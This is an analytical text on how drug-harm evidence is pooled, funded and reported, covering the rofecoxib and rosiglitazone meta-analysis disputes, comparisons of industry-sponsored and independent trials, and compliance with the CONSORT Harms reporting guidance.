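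A trial in which nobody has the event gives no relative risk, because zero divided by zero has no value. If only one group has events, the ratio is either zero or infinite. Many analysts avoid this by adding half an event to each group, as Moore, Derry and colleagues did in *Tolerability and adverse events in clinical trials of celecoxib* (2005). When the groups are unequal, this can create a difference that isn't in the data. If nobody has a heart attack among 200 people on a drug and 100 on placebo, adding half an event to each group makes the drug appear to halve the risk. One such trial has very little weight in the pooled result, but a drug may have dozens of them. Analysts can instead leave out trials with no events, but this ignores the many people who took the drug without having one.

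Pooling also can't make up for a shortage of events. *Cardiovascular safety of lumiracoxib* found 11 trials that compared this COX-2 painkiller with a placebo, but only 6 reported any heart attacks, strokes or cardiovascular deaths. Those 6 trials had 6 events among 4,122 people on lumiracoxib and 1 among 1,680 on placebo. The pooled odds ratio, which is close to the relative risk when events are rare, was 1.10 (0.31 to 3.94). The result is compatible with the drug cutting the risk by about two-thirds or nearly quadrupling it.

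### Three pooled analyses of rofecoxib

After VIGOR found more heart attacks on rofecoxib than on naproxen, Merck pooled individual patient records from across its rofecoxib trials. *Cardiovascular thrombotic events in controlled, clinical trials of rofecoxib* (2001) covers 23 trials with more than 28,000 patients. It reports more events on rofecoxib than on naproxen, but no excess over placebo or other painkillers. It concludes that naproxen's effect on platelets was the likely reason for the difference.

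Jüni, Nartey and colleagues published *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004), a cumulative meta-analysis, five weeks after Merck withdrew the drug. They pooled 18 Merck-sponsored trials with 25,273 patients and counted 52 heart attacks on rofecoxib and 12 in the comparison groups. By the end of 2000, the relative risk was already 2.30 (1.22 to 4.33). They concluded that rofecoxib should have come off the market several years earlier.

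The pooled result depended heavily on VIGOR. The nine comparisons pooled before it, with 5,193 patients and 16 heart attacks, showed no sign of an excess. Adding VIGOR, which had 24 heart attacks, made an excess likely but not quite statistically significant. A six-week trial with 978 patients and 4 heart attacks then made it significant. Pooling therefore did not uncover a harm that VIGOR had missed, and much of the evidence still came from VIGOR, whose interpretation was disputed.

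Joseph Ross and colleagues (2009) avoided the argument about naproxen by using only placebo-controlled trials. They had data from 30 trials with 20,152 people, available through lawsuits against Merck. They counted deaths from any cause as well as clot-related events. All six researchers had been paid consultants for the plaintiffs, according to Mount Sinai's *Trial Data Conclude That Cardiovascular Risks Associated with Vioxx*.

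| Data available by | Relative risk on rofecoxib |
|---|---|
| December 2000 | 2.18 (0.93 to 5.81) |
| June 2001 | 1.35 (1.00 to 1.96) |
| April 2002 | 1.39 (1.07 to 1.80) |
| September 2004 | 1.43 (1.16 to 1.76) |

The estimate fell sharply in the first half of 2001, but it also became much more precise. In December 2000, a reader would have had reason to worry but could not have ruled out chance. By April 2002, more than two years before the withdrawal, chance was an unlikely explanation. Ordinary medical records did not reveal the risk any sooner. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* found a significant association in British records only after the drug had been on the market for three years.

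### Why the rofecoxib analyses disagreed

The three analyses drew on many of the same trials, but they differed in what they compared and counted.

| Analysis | Compared with | Events counted | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merck, 2001 | Placebo | Heart attacks, strokes, and deaths from cardiovascular causes, bleeding or unknown causes | 0.84 (0.51 to 1.38) |
| Merck, 2001 | Painkillers other than naproxen | The same | 0.79 (0.40 to 1.55) |
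| Merck, 2001 | Naproxen | The same | 1.69 (1.07 to 2.69) |
| Jüni and colleagues, all data | All of these together | Heart attacks | 2.24 (1.24 to 4.02) |
| Ross and colleagues, June 2001 data | Placebo | Clot-related events and deaths from any cause | 1.35 (1.00 to 1.96) |

When Jüni and colleagues separated the comparison groups, the relative risk of heart attack with rofecoxib was 2.93 against naproxen, 1.55 against other painkillers and only 1.04 (0.34 to 3.12) against placebo. They correctly noted that these differences could easily be due to chance, but the placebo-controlled trials were short and had few heart attacks, so a test for differences had little power. Their stronger argument came from combining 11 observational studies of naproxen. They found that it reduced heart attacks by about 14%, far too little to explain the difference in VIGOR. Together, these results made harm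 from rofecoxib a more likely explanation than protection from naproxen, but they did not show directly that rofecoxib was worse than a placebo.

Merck also combined heart attacks with strokes, which makes an effect on heart attacks harder to see. In the data of Jüni and colleagues, rofecoxib more than doubled the risk of a heart attack but had no visible effect on strokes (relative risk 1.02). Merck said it had chosen the combined measure before it pooled the data. Its older trials had no independent committee to check events, and such committees usually confirm reported heart attacks, strokes and deaths.

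Ross and colleagues probably found a larger excess partly because they counted every death, including the extra deaths in the Alzheimer trials, many of which had no obvious connection with the heart. Their analysis is therefore better evidence that rofecoxib was harmful than that it caused heart attacks. They and Jüni's group decided what to count after Merck had withdrawn the drug, so they already knew what kind of harm to look for.

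Merck's result conflicts less with the others than its conclusion suggests. Its confidence interval against placebo reached 1.38, so it did not rule out the 35% increase that Ross and colleagues calculated from data up to June 2001. In Merck's last update before the withdrawal, with data up to June 2003, the relative risk was 1.14 (0.77 to 1.68), an interval that also includes Ross and colleagues' final figure of 1.43. Merck nevertheless told the FDA's advisers in 2005 that the data available before APPROVe had not suggested a higher risk than with placebo.

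About 60% of the patient-years in Merck's first comparison with placebo came from the two Alzheimer trials. In the final data from those trials, 42 people on rofecoxib and 48 on placebo had confirmed clot-related events, and the relative risk was 1.01. But the difference between the groups reversed after 18 months, from 16 events on rofecoxib and 32 on placebo to 26 on rofecoxib and 16 on placebo. Merck attributed the change to chance. This was reasonable when the company had only those trials, but APPROVe then found an excess of events on rofecoxib that also appeared after 18 months.

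Access to data determined who could have found the harm and when. Merck had individual patient records from the start. Jüni and colleagues identified 32 suitable trials but had to drop 14 because they could find no cardiovascular data, and they relied on FDA files for many of the rest. Ross and colleagues needed the lawsuits to get their data. Their cumulative analysis shows what Merck could have calculated in 2001 but an independent researcher could not.

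### The dispute over rosiglitazone

GSK sold rosiglitazone as Avandia to lower blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes. In 2004 the company settled New York State's lawsuit over paroxetine, the drug in Study 329, and agreed to post its trial results online. Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski of the Cleveland Clinic searched these results for heart attacks.

*Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death* (Nissen and Wolski, 2007) combined 42 trials with 27,847 patients. The odds of a heart attack were 1.43 times as high on rosiglitazone as on placebo or other diabetes treatments (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.98), and the odds of cardiovascular death were 1.64 times as high (0.98 to 2.74). Two months later, the FDA's advisers voted 20 to 3 that the drug increased cardiac risk. The FDA introduced its cardiovascular requirement for new diabetes drugs in 2008.

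The result was based on only 86 heart attacks on rosiglitazone and 72 in the comparison groups. Combining all the patients as if they were in one trial would have made the drug look slightly protective, with heart attacks in 0.55% of people on rosiglitazone and 0.59% of the others. This is partly because many trials with few heart attacks had put more people on rosiglitazone than on the comparison treatment. Comparing the groups within each trial was the right way to deal with this, but it made the result depend on how the analysts handled trials with almost no heart attacks.

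In 2010, the FDA examined a larger set of 54 rosiglitazone trials. According to *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events*, 15 had no major cardiovascular events and another 21 had events in only one group. That left 18 trials from which anyone could calculate an ordinary relative risk. In about two-thirds of the trials, a larger share of the comparison group than of the rosiglitazone group left early. If researchers stopped following people who left, they had less time to record heart attacks in the comparison group, which would exaggerate the drug's risk. Nissen and Wolski could not adjust for this because they lacked individual patient records.

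Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009), in *Rosiglitazone*, repeated the analysis with several reasonable methods and warned that results from trials with so few events can vary substantially with the choice of method. *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk*, a review of this class of drugs, notes that the increase in heart attacks was not statistically significant under some other methods, but that every meta-analysis of rosiglitazone trials it considered pointed towards harm. The objections therefore weakened the claim of statistical significance more than the suspicion of harm.

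Two further analyses supported that suspicion. *Thiazolidinediones* reports that a 2007 analysis of four trials, with 14,291 people, found a relative risk of 1.42 (1.06 to 1.93) for heart attacks and 2.09 (1.52 to 2.88) for heart failure. Nissen and Wolski updated their own analysis in 2010 with 56 trials and 35,531 patients. According to Medical Xpress (2010), they estimated a 28% to 39% increase in heart attacks but found no significant increase in cardiovascular deaths.

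Only one trial, RECORD, was designed to measure rosiglitazone's long-term cardiovascular effects. European regulators had requested it in 2000. It randomised 4,447 people already taking one of two older diabetes drugs either to add rosiglitazone or to take both older drugs together. The 2009 results showed more heart failure on rosiglitazone but no increase in cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks and strokes. For heart attacks alone, the hazard ratio was 1.14 (0.80 to 1.63), which was compatible both with no effect and with the 43% increase reported in the 2007 meta-analysis. Patients and doctors also knew who was taking rosiglitazone, which could have influenced the events they reported.

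In 2010 European regulators took rosiglitazone off the market and the FDA severely restricted its use. The FDA then asked the Duke Clinical Research Institute to have independent experts reclassify the events in RECORD. Their review confirmed the original findings, as *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* describes, and the FDA lifted most of its restrictions in 2013. The review was good evidence that biased classification had not produced the reassuring result, but it could not correct for the trial's limited size or for patients knowing which treatment they were taking.

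GSK later shared individual patient records with outside researchers. *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data* (Wallach et al., 2020) used these records from 33 trials with 21,156 patients. Of the 29 trials that could be compared with the summaries used in earlier meta-analyses, 26 had more heart attacks in the patient records. Rosiglitazone increased the odds of heart failure by 54% (14% to 109%). For heart attacks, the odds ratio was 1.17 (0.92 to 1.51), and adding trials with only summary data lowered it to 1.09 (0.88 to 1.35). The increase in heart failure is well established, but thirteen years of pooled analyses had not settled whether rosiglitazone causes heart attacks.

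### What pooling cannot repair

Suppose 20 trials each give a drug to 1,000 people without asking them about sexual problems. If no patient volunteers a complaint, then by the rule of three the upper limit on the rate is 3 in 1,000 for each trial and 3 in 20,000 for all 20 together. Pooling makes the figure look twenty times as precise, but it is still worthless because nobody asked the patients. Averaging many tests of an AI model would mislead in the same way if they all used the same weak prompts.

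Pfizer helped to fund a meta-analysis of celecoxib by Moore and colleagues and gave them unusually good access to its documents. They received reports or detailed summaries of 31 trials with 39,605 patients, including 180,000 pages of full reports on 23 of the trials. But staff in these trials had asked patients about symptoms "not associated with their arthritis", so a patient who blamed arthritis for a new pain might not have mentioned it. No independent committee had checked any of the adverse events. The analysis found no difference in heart attacks between celecoxib and older painkillers, but pooling many patients could not correct for events that doctors had missed or misdiagnosed.

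The rofecoxib trials suggest that having an outside committee review adverse events can greatly change the measured risk. Jüni and colleagues found a relative risk of 3.88 for heart attacks in trials with such a committee and 0.79 in the others. They suspected that doctors in the trials without a committee had misclassified some events. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, but VIGOR, which compared rofecoxib with naproxen, was among the trials with a committee, so the choice of comparison drug may explain part of it.

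Pooling trials also doesn't correct coding errors that a company repeats in every trial. A search for "suicide attempt" would miss attempts that coders had labelled "emotional lability", however many antidepressant trials it covered. To catch those attempts, experts would first have to reclassify the original reports, as they did for the FDA.

Pooling cannot make up for the exclusion of high-risk patients. Jüni and colleagues calculated that rofecoxib would cause one extra heart attack a year for every 556 people like those in the trials. Middle-aged and older people on Medicaid in Tennessee who took the drug had eight times the trial patients' rate of heart attacks. For them, the same relative risk meant one extra heart attack a year for every 70 people treated.

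## Comparisons of industry-funded and independently funded trials

Merck, GSK and Roche all had money at stake in the trials that underreported harms, but researchers with nothing to sell neglect harms too, as the trials of exercise for back pain showed. To find out how much the money matters, researchers compare studies funded by drug companies with studies funded by governments, universities or charities.

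A company's interest could affect the evidence on harms in three ways. Its trials could record fewer harms because of the dose, the patients or the questions asked. Its articles could leave out more of the recorded harms. Its articles could also describe the same figures more favourably than others would. The evidence is strongest for favourable descriptions. The evidence that company trials record fewer harms is mixed, and company articles often report harms more completely than academic ones.

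All of these comparisons share a weakness, which is that nobody assigns funders to trials at random. A company chooses its own drug, dose, comparison treatment and patients. A university team that chooses differently may get a different result even if both are equally honest.

### The Cochrane review

The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) covers 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The table shows how many times as often each feature appeared in the sponsored studies as in the others.

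| Feature of the study | Papers | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on benefit | 25 | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) |
| Favourable results on harm | 4 | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 29 | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) |
| Conclusions that agreed with the results | 6 | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) |

The estimate for harm is far less precise than the others. If 30% of independent studies report reassuring results on harm, then by these figures the share among sponsored studies could be anywhere from 19% to 88%. For favourable conclusions, the same 30% gives a range of only 36% to 45%. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as very low for harm results and low for conclusions.

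The review's summary calls the harm results "similar", although the estimate for harms is slightly higher than the one for conclusions. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* says an earlier version of the review, with 48 papers, showed that sponsored studies were less likely to find harms. The 2017 figures don't support either statement.

By the usual standards, sponsored studies did about as well as the others on randomisation, follow-up and selective reporting of outcomes, and they more often had satisfactory blinding. But those standards don't cover whether the dose was typical or whether staff asked about sexual problems, so a trial can meet all of them and still miss harms.

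Newer comparisons mostly concern trial results in general rather than harms. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* reports no link between industry funding and the size of a treatment's effect in cardiovascular trials, but only 12% of the trials were independent, so a link would have been hard to detect.

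### How often the studies found harm

*Adverse effects of inhaled corticosteroids in funded and nonfunded studies* (Nieto and colleagues, 2007) examined 504 studies of a type of asthma drug that can slow growth and reduce bone density. The studies dated from 1993 to 2002, according to HealthDay's *Drug Company-Funded Asthma Drug Studies More Positive* (2007). Of the 275 studies funded by the drug's manufacturer, 34.5% found a statistically significant difference in adverse effects, compared with 65.1% of the other 229. The ratio between these shares was 0.53 (0.44 to 0.64), but it rose to 0.94 (0.77 to 1.15) when Nieto and colleagues adjusted for differences in design, such as the dose.

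Study design alone could produce the whole gap between company and independent findings. Suppose that 80% of high-dose studies and 20% of low-dose studies find a significant harm, regardless of who funds them. If companies use a high dose in a quarter of their studies and independent researchers do so in three-quarters of theirs, 35% of company studies and 65% of independent studies will find harm. The difference disappears when analysts compare studies at the same dose.

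Golder and Loke (2008), in *Is there evidence for biased reporting of published adverse effects data*, treat the design features as confounders, outside influences that distort the comparison. That is right if the question is whether company researchers would miss harms that others would find in an identical study. But if a company chose a low dose to make the drug look safer, the company's interest affected the results through the dose, and adjusting for dose removes the effect the comparison was meant to measure.

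The companies may also have had good reasons for their choices, such as testing the doses that doctors usually prescribe. Independent researchers may have used higher doses and longer follow-up because they were looking for a harm they already suspected. The company studies more often had efficacy as their stated main aim, which fits this explanation. The adjusted figure can't show which motive mattered more.

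The best evidence that industry-funded studies recorded fewer harms concerns what they measured. *Evaluating and Optimising the Retrieval of Research Evidence for Systematic Reviews*, a doctoral thesis (Golder, 2013), reports that they were more likely than independently funded ones to rely only on medical histories, routine laboratory tests or levels of the hormone cortisol, and less likely to measure height or bone density. A study that doesn't measure children's height is unlikely to detect slower growth, even if everything else is reported honestly.

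Two smaller comparisons that Golder describes had similar results. Industry-funded studies found a weaker link between newer contraceptive pills and blood clots in the veins than other studies did, and Merck-funded studies found that naproxen gave the heart more protection. Each comparison covered only 10 or 11 studies, did not adjust for differences between them, and was added to an analysis that had another purpose.

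A later and seemingly more striking example is *Testosterone therapy and cardiovascular events among men* (Xu, Freeman and colleagues, 2013), which pooled 27 placebo-controlled trials with 2,994 men. In the 14 trials that Xu and colleagues classed as independent, the odds of a cardiovascular event were 2.06 times as high on testosterone as on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.17). In the 13 industry-funded trials, the odds ratio was 0.89 (0.50 to 1.60). Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 3 times in 100.

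However, the two sets of trials enrolled different kinds of men. The independent set included 221 men with alcoholic cirrhosis, 209 frail older men, and the participants in two heart failure trials. In this set, 8% of the men had an event, compared with 4% in the industry set. If testosterone is dangerous mainly to men who are already ill, both results could be correct. Researchers also stopped the trial in frail men early because of adverse events among those taking testosterone, and early stopping tends to exaggerate a difference.

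The classification by funder was also loose. Manufacturers supplied the medication for five of the "independent" trials, and those five included about half of the men in that set. Xu and colleagues originally planned to compare the trials only by the men's testosterone levels, and added the comparison by funder later. None of the trials was designed mainly to measure cardiovascular risk, and for 17 of the 27, they had to work out the number of events from withdrawals or general lists of adverse events. The difference between the industry-funded and independent trials is a good reason to investigate testosterone further, but it is weak evidence that sponsors hid a harm.

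Comparing similar trials within the same meta-analysis greatly reduces such confounding, as *Combining meta-epidemiological study datasets on commercial funding* points out. In *The Impact of Drug Trials With Financial Conflict of Interests*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2021) took a random sample of 96 Cochrane meta-analyses and recalculated as many as they could without the trials that had industry money or authors with industry ties. The conclusion about major adverse events changed in 3 of 27 meta-analyses, and no conclusion about serious adverse events changed. When they removed only the industry-funded trials, no conclusion about either kind of adverse event changed.

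Removing the company trials changed the result of three meta-analyses, each time from a significant difference to a non-significant one. If company trials had been weakening the evidence of harm, removing them should sometimes have made a non-significant difference significant. But removing trials also leaves fewer patients, which makes a real harm harder to detect. And 15% of the trials did not report their funding, so some company trials may have stayed in. The study is modest evidence against the idea that including company trials routinely reverses the conclusion about a drug's harms.

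### How fully the articles reported harms

Golder and Loke found six earlier studies that compared harms by funder. In a thesis, Golder rated one of them, a 2003 survey of 370 drug trials by Als-Nielsen and colleagues, as probably the most robust. In that survey, 128 of 146 trials with funding from for-profit organisations (88%) reported adverse events, compared with 32 of 67 trials with non-profit funding (48%). The for-profit trials also tended to report more adverse events among patients on the new treatment, which is the opposite of what we would expect if sponsors were concealing harms.

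Regulation is a likely reason, because companies must give regulators extensive safety data before they can sell a drug, while university teams often have no such duty when they publish an article. Despite their faults, Roche's orlistat trials were designed to include between 9 and 17 visits per participant in the first year. Schroll and colleagues found that the plans also included routine laboratory tests, heart tracings and vitamin measurements.

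Other comparisons also found that academic trials often report harms badly, as did Riveros and colleagues in the small sample of academic articles they checked. *Phase IV Drug Trials With a Canadian Site* compares 864 trials of drugs already on sale. The industry-funded trials were larger, more likely to have published results, and quicker to publish them.

Harms are also often neglected in trials where drug companies play little part. *An evaluation of the completeness of safety reporting* (Turner, Singh and colleagues, 2011) examined 205 trials of complementary treatments such as acupuncture, fish oil and herbal medicines. Industry had funded only 16% of them. Of the articles, 79 (39%) did not mention harms. The odds of adequate reporting were 2.49 times as high for industry-funded trials (confidence interval 0.98 to 6.32), though chance could explain the difference. For this calculation,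 Turner and colleagues counted an article as adequate even if it only stated that no harms had occurred, so the figure may partly reflect companies' readiness to call their products harmless.

These surveys measure whether an article covers harms, not what share of the recorded harms it includes. Suppose a company records 1,000 adverse events and publishes 300 in a table, while a university team records 50 and mentions none. The company's article looks better in a survey and tells readers more, but it omits 700 events. Researchers have often measured such omissions in company trials because regulators hold the full reports. Most academic trials have no comparable document, so nobody knows whether articles about them omit a larger or smaller share. The National Cancer Institute's database, which *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites, is an exception.

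### How authors described the results

Company-funded studies differ most clearly from others in their conclusions. Among the corticosteroid studies that found a significant increase in adverse effects, authors with company funding called the drug "safe" 3.68 times as often as other authors did (2.14 to 6.33). All of these studies had published the increase, so missing data can't explain the difference.

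The comparison may still exaggerate the bias. A significant fall in cortisol on a blood test can be harmless to the patient, while slower growth in a child is harder to dismiss. Company studies used lower doses and measured growth less often, so some of the harms they found may have been milder, and calling the drug "safe" may have been fair in those cases.

Other studies make it less likely that milder harms explain the whole difference. Golder and Loke found evidence in four of the six studies they reviewed that authors with industry funding were more likely to conclude that a drug was safe. In a 1994 study of arthritis painkillers, Rochon and colleagues found that trial authors often judged the manufacturer's drug less toxic than its rival even when no statistical test supported the claim. Als-Nielsen and colleagues found that trial authors with for-profit funding recommended the new treatment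 more often, regardless of its measured benefits and harms. Lundh and colleagues found that the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their results less often than those of other studies did.

The main weakness of this evidence is that it depends on reviewers' judgements of whether a conclusion is too favourable. Reviewers who distrust drug companies may judge their articles more harshly, and only two of Golder and Loke's six studies tried to hide the funder or authors from the reviewers. The conclusions that Lundh and colleagues examined covered benefits as well as harms. Even so, the evidence that funding affects conclusions includes more studies, more precise estimates and fewer contrary results than the evidence that companies record or report fewer harms.

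Authors may already hold favorable opinions before companies fund them, though. One of the six studies, by Stelfox and colleagues, found that authors who defended a treatment's safety were more likely to have financial ties to its manufacturer, but also to competing manufacturers, which have little reason to pay for praise of another company's product. Companies may prefer to work with doctors who already think well of drugs.

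### What independent funding would change

Independent funding would probably help most with decisions that a sponsor's interest can influence, such as the dose, the comparison drug and the wording of the conclusion. It would not by itself make staff ask patients about side effects or make authors publish the answers. If staff wait for patients to complain, a publicly funded trial will miss the same symptoms as a company trial, just as an independent tester who uses weak prompts will miss an AI model's abilities. Fixing those faults requires rules that apply to every trial, whoever funds it.

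Researchers can also have a stake in a treatment without company funding. Golder describes two studies of surgery in which articles by a single surgeon reported significantly fewer complications than articles with authors from other specialties. Surgeons may be reluctant to find fault with their own operations, and public funding would not change that. Other possible explanations are that better surgeons are more likely to publish their results, or that neurologists look harder for complications than surgeons do.

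Independent trials may also be smaller. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial plans, cites a median cost of $21.4 million for a late-stage industry-funded trial and an average of about £1.3 million for trials funded by Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research. The two figures cover different kinds of trial, so the comparison is rough. A smaller trial has less statistical power, so a public body that replaced a company's large trial with a small one of its own could remove the conflict of interest but be more likely to miss a harm.

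One way to avoid that trade-off is to let companies keep paying for large trials while people with no stake in the drug choose the dose, the comparison treatment and the questions, and write the conclusions.

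## Surveys of journal articles before and after the CONSORT harms guidance

Articles often say too little about harms, whoever paid for the trial, so researchers and journal editors have tried to agree on what every article should include. To check whether authors comply, researchers count how many published articles contain each piece of information. They need only the articles, not registry entries or company reports, so they can cover hundreds of trials in any field of medicine. But they can't tell whether an article left out harmful events, so one that describes its methods well can get a high score even if it omits a death.

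### The early surveys

In 2001 Ioannidis and Lau examined articles on trials from seven areas of medicine and found that a typical article gave its safety results about as much space as the authors' names and affiliations. Loke and Derry surveyed 185 trials that major journals had published in 1997. According to Schroll and colleagues, 14% of the articles did not mention adverse reactions, and another 32% made only general statements or did not give figures for each group, so readers of nearly half the articles could not compare the treatments' harms. Only 16% described how staff had identified the events, although the method of asking can change the count severalfold.

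At the time, authors could use the CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) checklist, which dates from 1996 and has the endorsement of many journals. It covered matters such as randomisation and sample size in detail but had only one item on harms. In November 2004 a group that included Ioannidis published an extension, CONSORT Harms, with ten recommendations.

### What the 2004 guidance asks authors to do

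In plain words, the ten recommendations are:

1. In the title and abstract, say that the trial collected data on harms as well as benefits.
2. In the introduction, say that the trial addresses harms.
3. List the adverse events studied and define each one, including how staff graded its severity and whether they expected it.
4. Explain how and when staff collected the information, how they judged whether the treatment caused an event, and any rule for stopping the trial because of harm.
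5. Describe the planned analysis, including how coders grouped events and how analysts counted repeated events in one person.
6. Give the number of people in each group who withdrew because of harms.
7. Give the number of people included in each analysis of harms.
8. Give the absolute risk of each event in each group, with its type, severity and seriousness.
9. Describe any analyses of subgroups, and any exploratory analyses.
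10. Discuss benefits and harms in a balanced way, including the trial's limitations and evidence from elsewhere.

Suppose an article on a 12-week trial with 300 people in each group says only that "the drug was well tolerated". That sentence meets none of the ten recommendations. A better version might read:

> At weeks 2, 6 and 12, nurses who did not know which treatment patients were taking asked them an open question and then read out a list of 20 symptoms. All 600 patients took at least one dose. Dizziness affected 45 of 300 patients (15%) on the drug and 15 of 300 (5%) on placebo, a difference of 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5 to 15). It was severe in 6 patients on the drug and 1 on placebo. Nine patients on the drug and one on placebo stopped treatment because of it. Two patients in each group had a serious adverse event, and nobody died. The appendix lists every event.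 The trial was too small to detect rare harms and too short to detect those that develop slowly.

The rest of the article would need to define "severe", explain the analysis and compare the dizziness with the drug's benefits. Both versions describe the same invented trial. Some doctors might still call the drug well tolerated after reading the second version, but they could also warn patients that it makes about one person in ten dizzy, which they could not have learned from the first.

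### Leading journals in 2015 and 2016

Phillips and colleagues surveyed 184 articles published more than ten years after the guidance. Some basic reporting was much better than in 1997. All but three articles mentioned adverse events, and 94% gave the frequency of at least some events in each group.

The articles were much weaker on methods. In 70 of them (38%), the authors did not say how staff had collected information on adverse events. (*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* gives this figure as 28%, but the survey's table has 38%.) Only 53 articles (29%) gave details such as the questions staff asked or the diaries patients kept.

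Of the 184 articles, 164 (89%) did not state who had judged whether the treatment caused an event. This omission matters because some articles used such judgements, even though doctors can rarely identify the cause of one patient's illness. Fifty-seven articles reported whether serious events were related to the treatment, and at least 37 of these did not state who had made that judgement. Only 17 of the 184 stated whether the people making such judgements knew which treatment the patient had received.

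In 89% of the articles, the authors also reported only some of the events they had collected, and they used many different rules to select them. About a quarter of the articles applied a frequency threshold, and 8% selected events judged to be related to the treatment. In 44 articles (24%), Phillips and colleagues could not tell whether no serious events had occurred or the authors had left them out. Of the 146 articles that gave how many people withdrew from the trial, 51 reported withdrawals due to adverse events, and only 12 of those named the events.

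In 84% of the articles, the authors counted only how many people had an event at least once, which hides repeated episodes, as the orlistat recount showed.

None of the 184 articles cited CONSORT Harms. Authors may have followed it without saying so, but many of its recommendations went unmet. Harms reporting is probably worse in medical journals as a whole, because Phillips and colleagues chose four of the most prestigious.

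Phillips and colleagues also question the guidance's recommendation of an intention-to-treat analysis for harms. Suppose a trial assigns 400 people to a drug, 100 of them never take it, and 30 of the other 300 develop a rash. The rate is 7.5% among everyone assigned to the drug but 10% among those who took it, and a patient deciding whether to take the drug needs the second figure. But leaving people out after randomisation can make the groups less alike. Authors can avoid the choice by giving both figures. In 17 of the articles, readers could not tell which people the authors had counted.

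Gaps in articles carry over into systematic reviews, which doctors use to compare treatments. In 2014 Saini and colleagues found that most of the reviews they examined lacked full data on the main harm of interest from at least one eligible trial.

### Articles in other journals

*Reporting of harms data in RCTs* (Hodkinson, Kirkham and colleagues, 2013) reviewed seven surveys that together had scored almost 800 articles against the 2004 recommendations. The table shows three of these surveys.

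| Share of articles that met the recommendation | Drugs for high blood pressure (41 articles, 2005–2010) | Complementary treatments (205 articles, 2009) | Leading general journals (102 articles, 2003 and 2006) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined the adverse events | 0% | 6% | 59% |
| Described how staff collected the data | 10% | 17% | 81% |
| Described the planned analysis | 0% | 6% | 44% |
| Gave withdrawals due to harms | 51% | 30% | 59% |
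| Gave the number of people analysed | 17% | 18% | 74% |
| Discussed benefits and harms in a balanced way | 5% | Not scored | 83% |

Leading journals do seem to publish better reports of harms, but differences in scoring probably account for part of the gap. A strict reader might look for the questions that staff asked, while a lenient one might accept a statement that they recorded adverse events. The survey of complementary treatments left the last recommendation unscored because the surveyors thought it too vague to judge objectively. In another of the seven surveys, 89% of 133 articles supposedly described how staff collected the data. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* reports that 89% of articles in what appears to be the same survey mentioned adverse events. The match suggests that someone counted any mention of adverse events as a description of the method, though it may be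 a coincidence.

The blood pressure survey is the most discouraging, because every article in it appeared after the guidance and in journals that endorsed CONSORT, but it was small and only one person extracted the data. According to Schroll and colleagues, only 18% of pediatric trials published between 2006 and 2009 reported harms adequately by the CONSORT standard. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites a later overview of 13 reviews, which found that 40% of trials defined the harms they studied and 44% made clear how staff had collected the information.

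### The 2022 revision and recent scores

When the group revised its guidance in *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration* (Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues, 2023), it acknowledged that authors had not applied the 2004 version consistently. It dropped the separate list of ten recommendations, changed 13 items in the main CONSORT checklist to cover harms as well as benefits, and added three new items. Authors could then describe harms using the main checklist alone.

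Under the new items, authors should explain how they identified events they had not planned to study. If they leave an outcome out of the article, they should give the reason and say where readers can find the data. If no harms occurred, they should say so.

Two small reviews have scored articles against the revised checklist. Behroozian, Ripan and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of Harms Reporting Quality in Randomized Controlled Trials of Aesthetic Rhinoplasty*, examined 58 trials of cosmetic nose surgery. The median article met 33% of the applicable items. Twenty-six articles did not report on harms, 21 reported that none had occurred, and 11 described some. None of the 58 explained why it had omitted an outcome or where to find the missing data. *Side-effects of mdma-assisted psychotherapy* scored eight trials and found a median of 50%, with none reaching the 70% that the reviewers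 considered adequate. Seven of the eight mentioned harms in the abstract, but none gave confidence intervals for differences in harms between groups.

The 33% and the 50% are not comparable. The MDMA reviewers used only the items that concern harms, while Behroozian and colleagues used the whole checklist, including items such as the scientific background, which every article met. Behroozian and colleagues also credited all 58 articles with balancing benefits and harms in their interpretation, although 26 of them contained nothing about harms. Under a stricter reading, the nose surgery articles would have scored even lower.

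Neither review can show whether the revision worked, because most of the articles predate it. Only three of the 58 nose surgery trials were published afterward. The low scores do show that authors rarely supplied this information without being asked.

Other recent evidence is mixed. *Harms of massage in persons with cancer or receiving treatment for cancer* found that 34 of 63 intervention studies reported nothing about adverse events, and the other 29 reported a median of 1.5 checklist items. *Adverse Events Reporting Quality of Randomized Controlled Trials of COVID-19 Vaccine* found a median score of 15 out of 21 on a list drawn from the 2004 recommendations. All of the vaccine articles reported serious adverse events and almost all stated when data were collected, but only 10% explained how repeated events were handled. Authors can evidently meet most of the standard when regulators, journals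 and the public are all watching for harms.

In May 2025, Phillips and Cornelius introduced twelve articles on adverse events in trials in the *Trials special series*. They wrote that researchers had developed better methods for collecting and reporting data on harms, but that there was little evidence that anyone was using them.

### Why improvement over time does not show that the guidance worked

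Harms reporting in leading journals improved between 1997 and 2015. The guidance appeared during that period, but other events in those years could explain the improvement just as well. Merck withdrew Vioxx less than two months before the guidance appeared, which gave authors and editors a strong reason to pay attention to harms. A 2007 US law required many trials to post their results, including adverse events, on ClinicalTrials.gov. Online appendices also gave authors more space.

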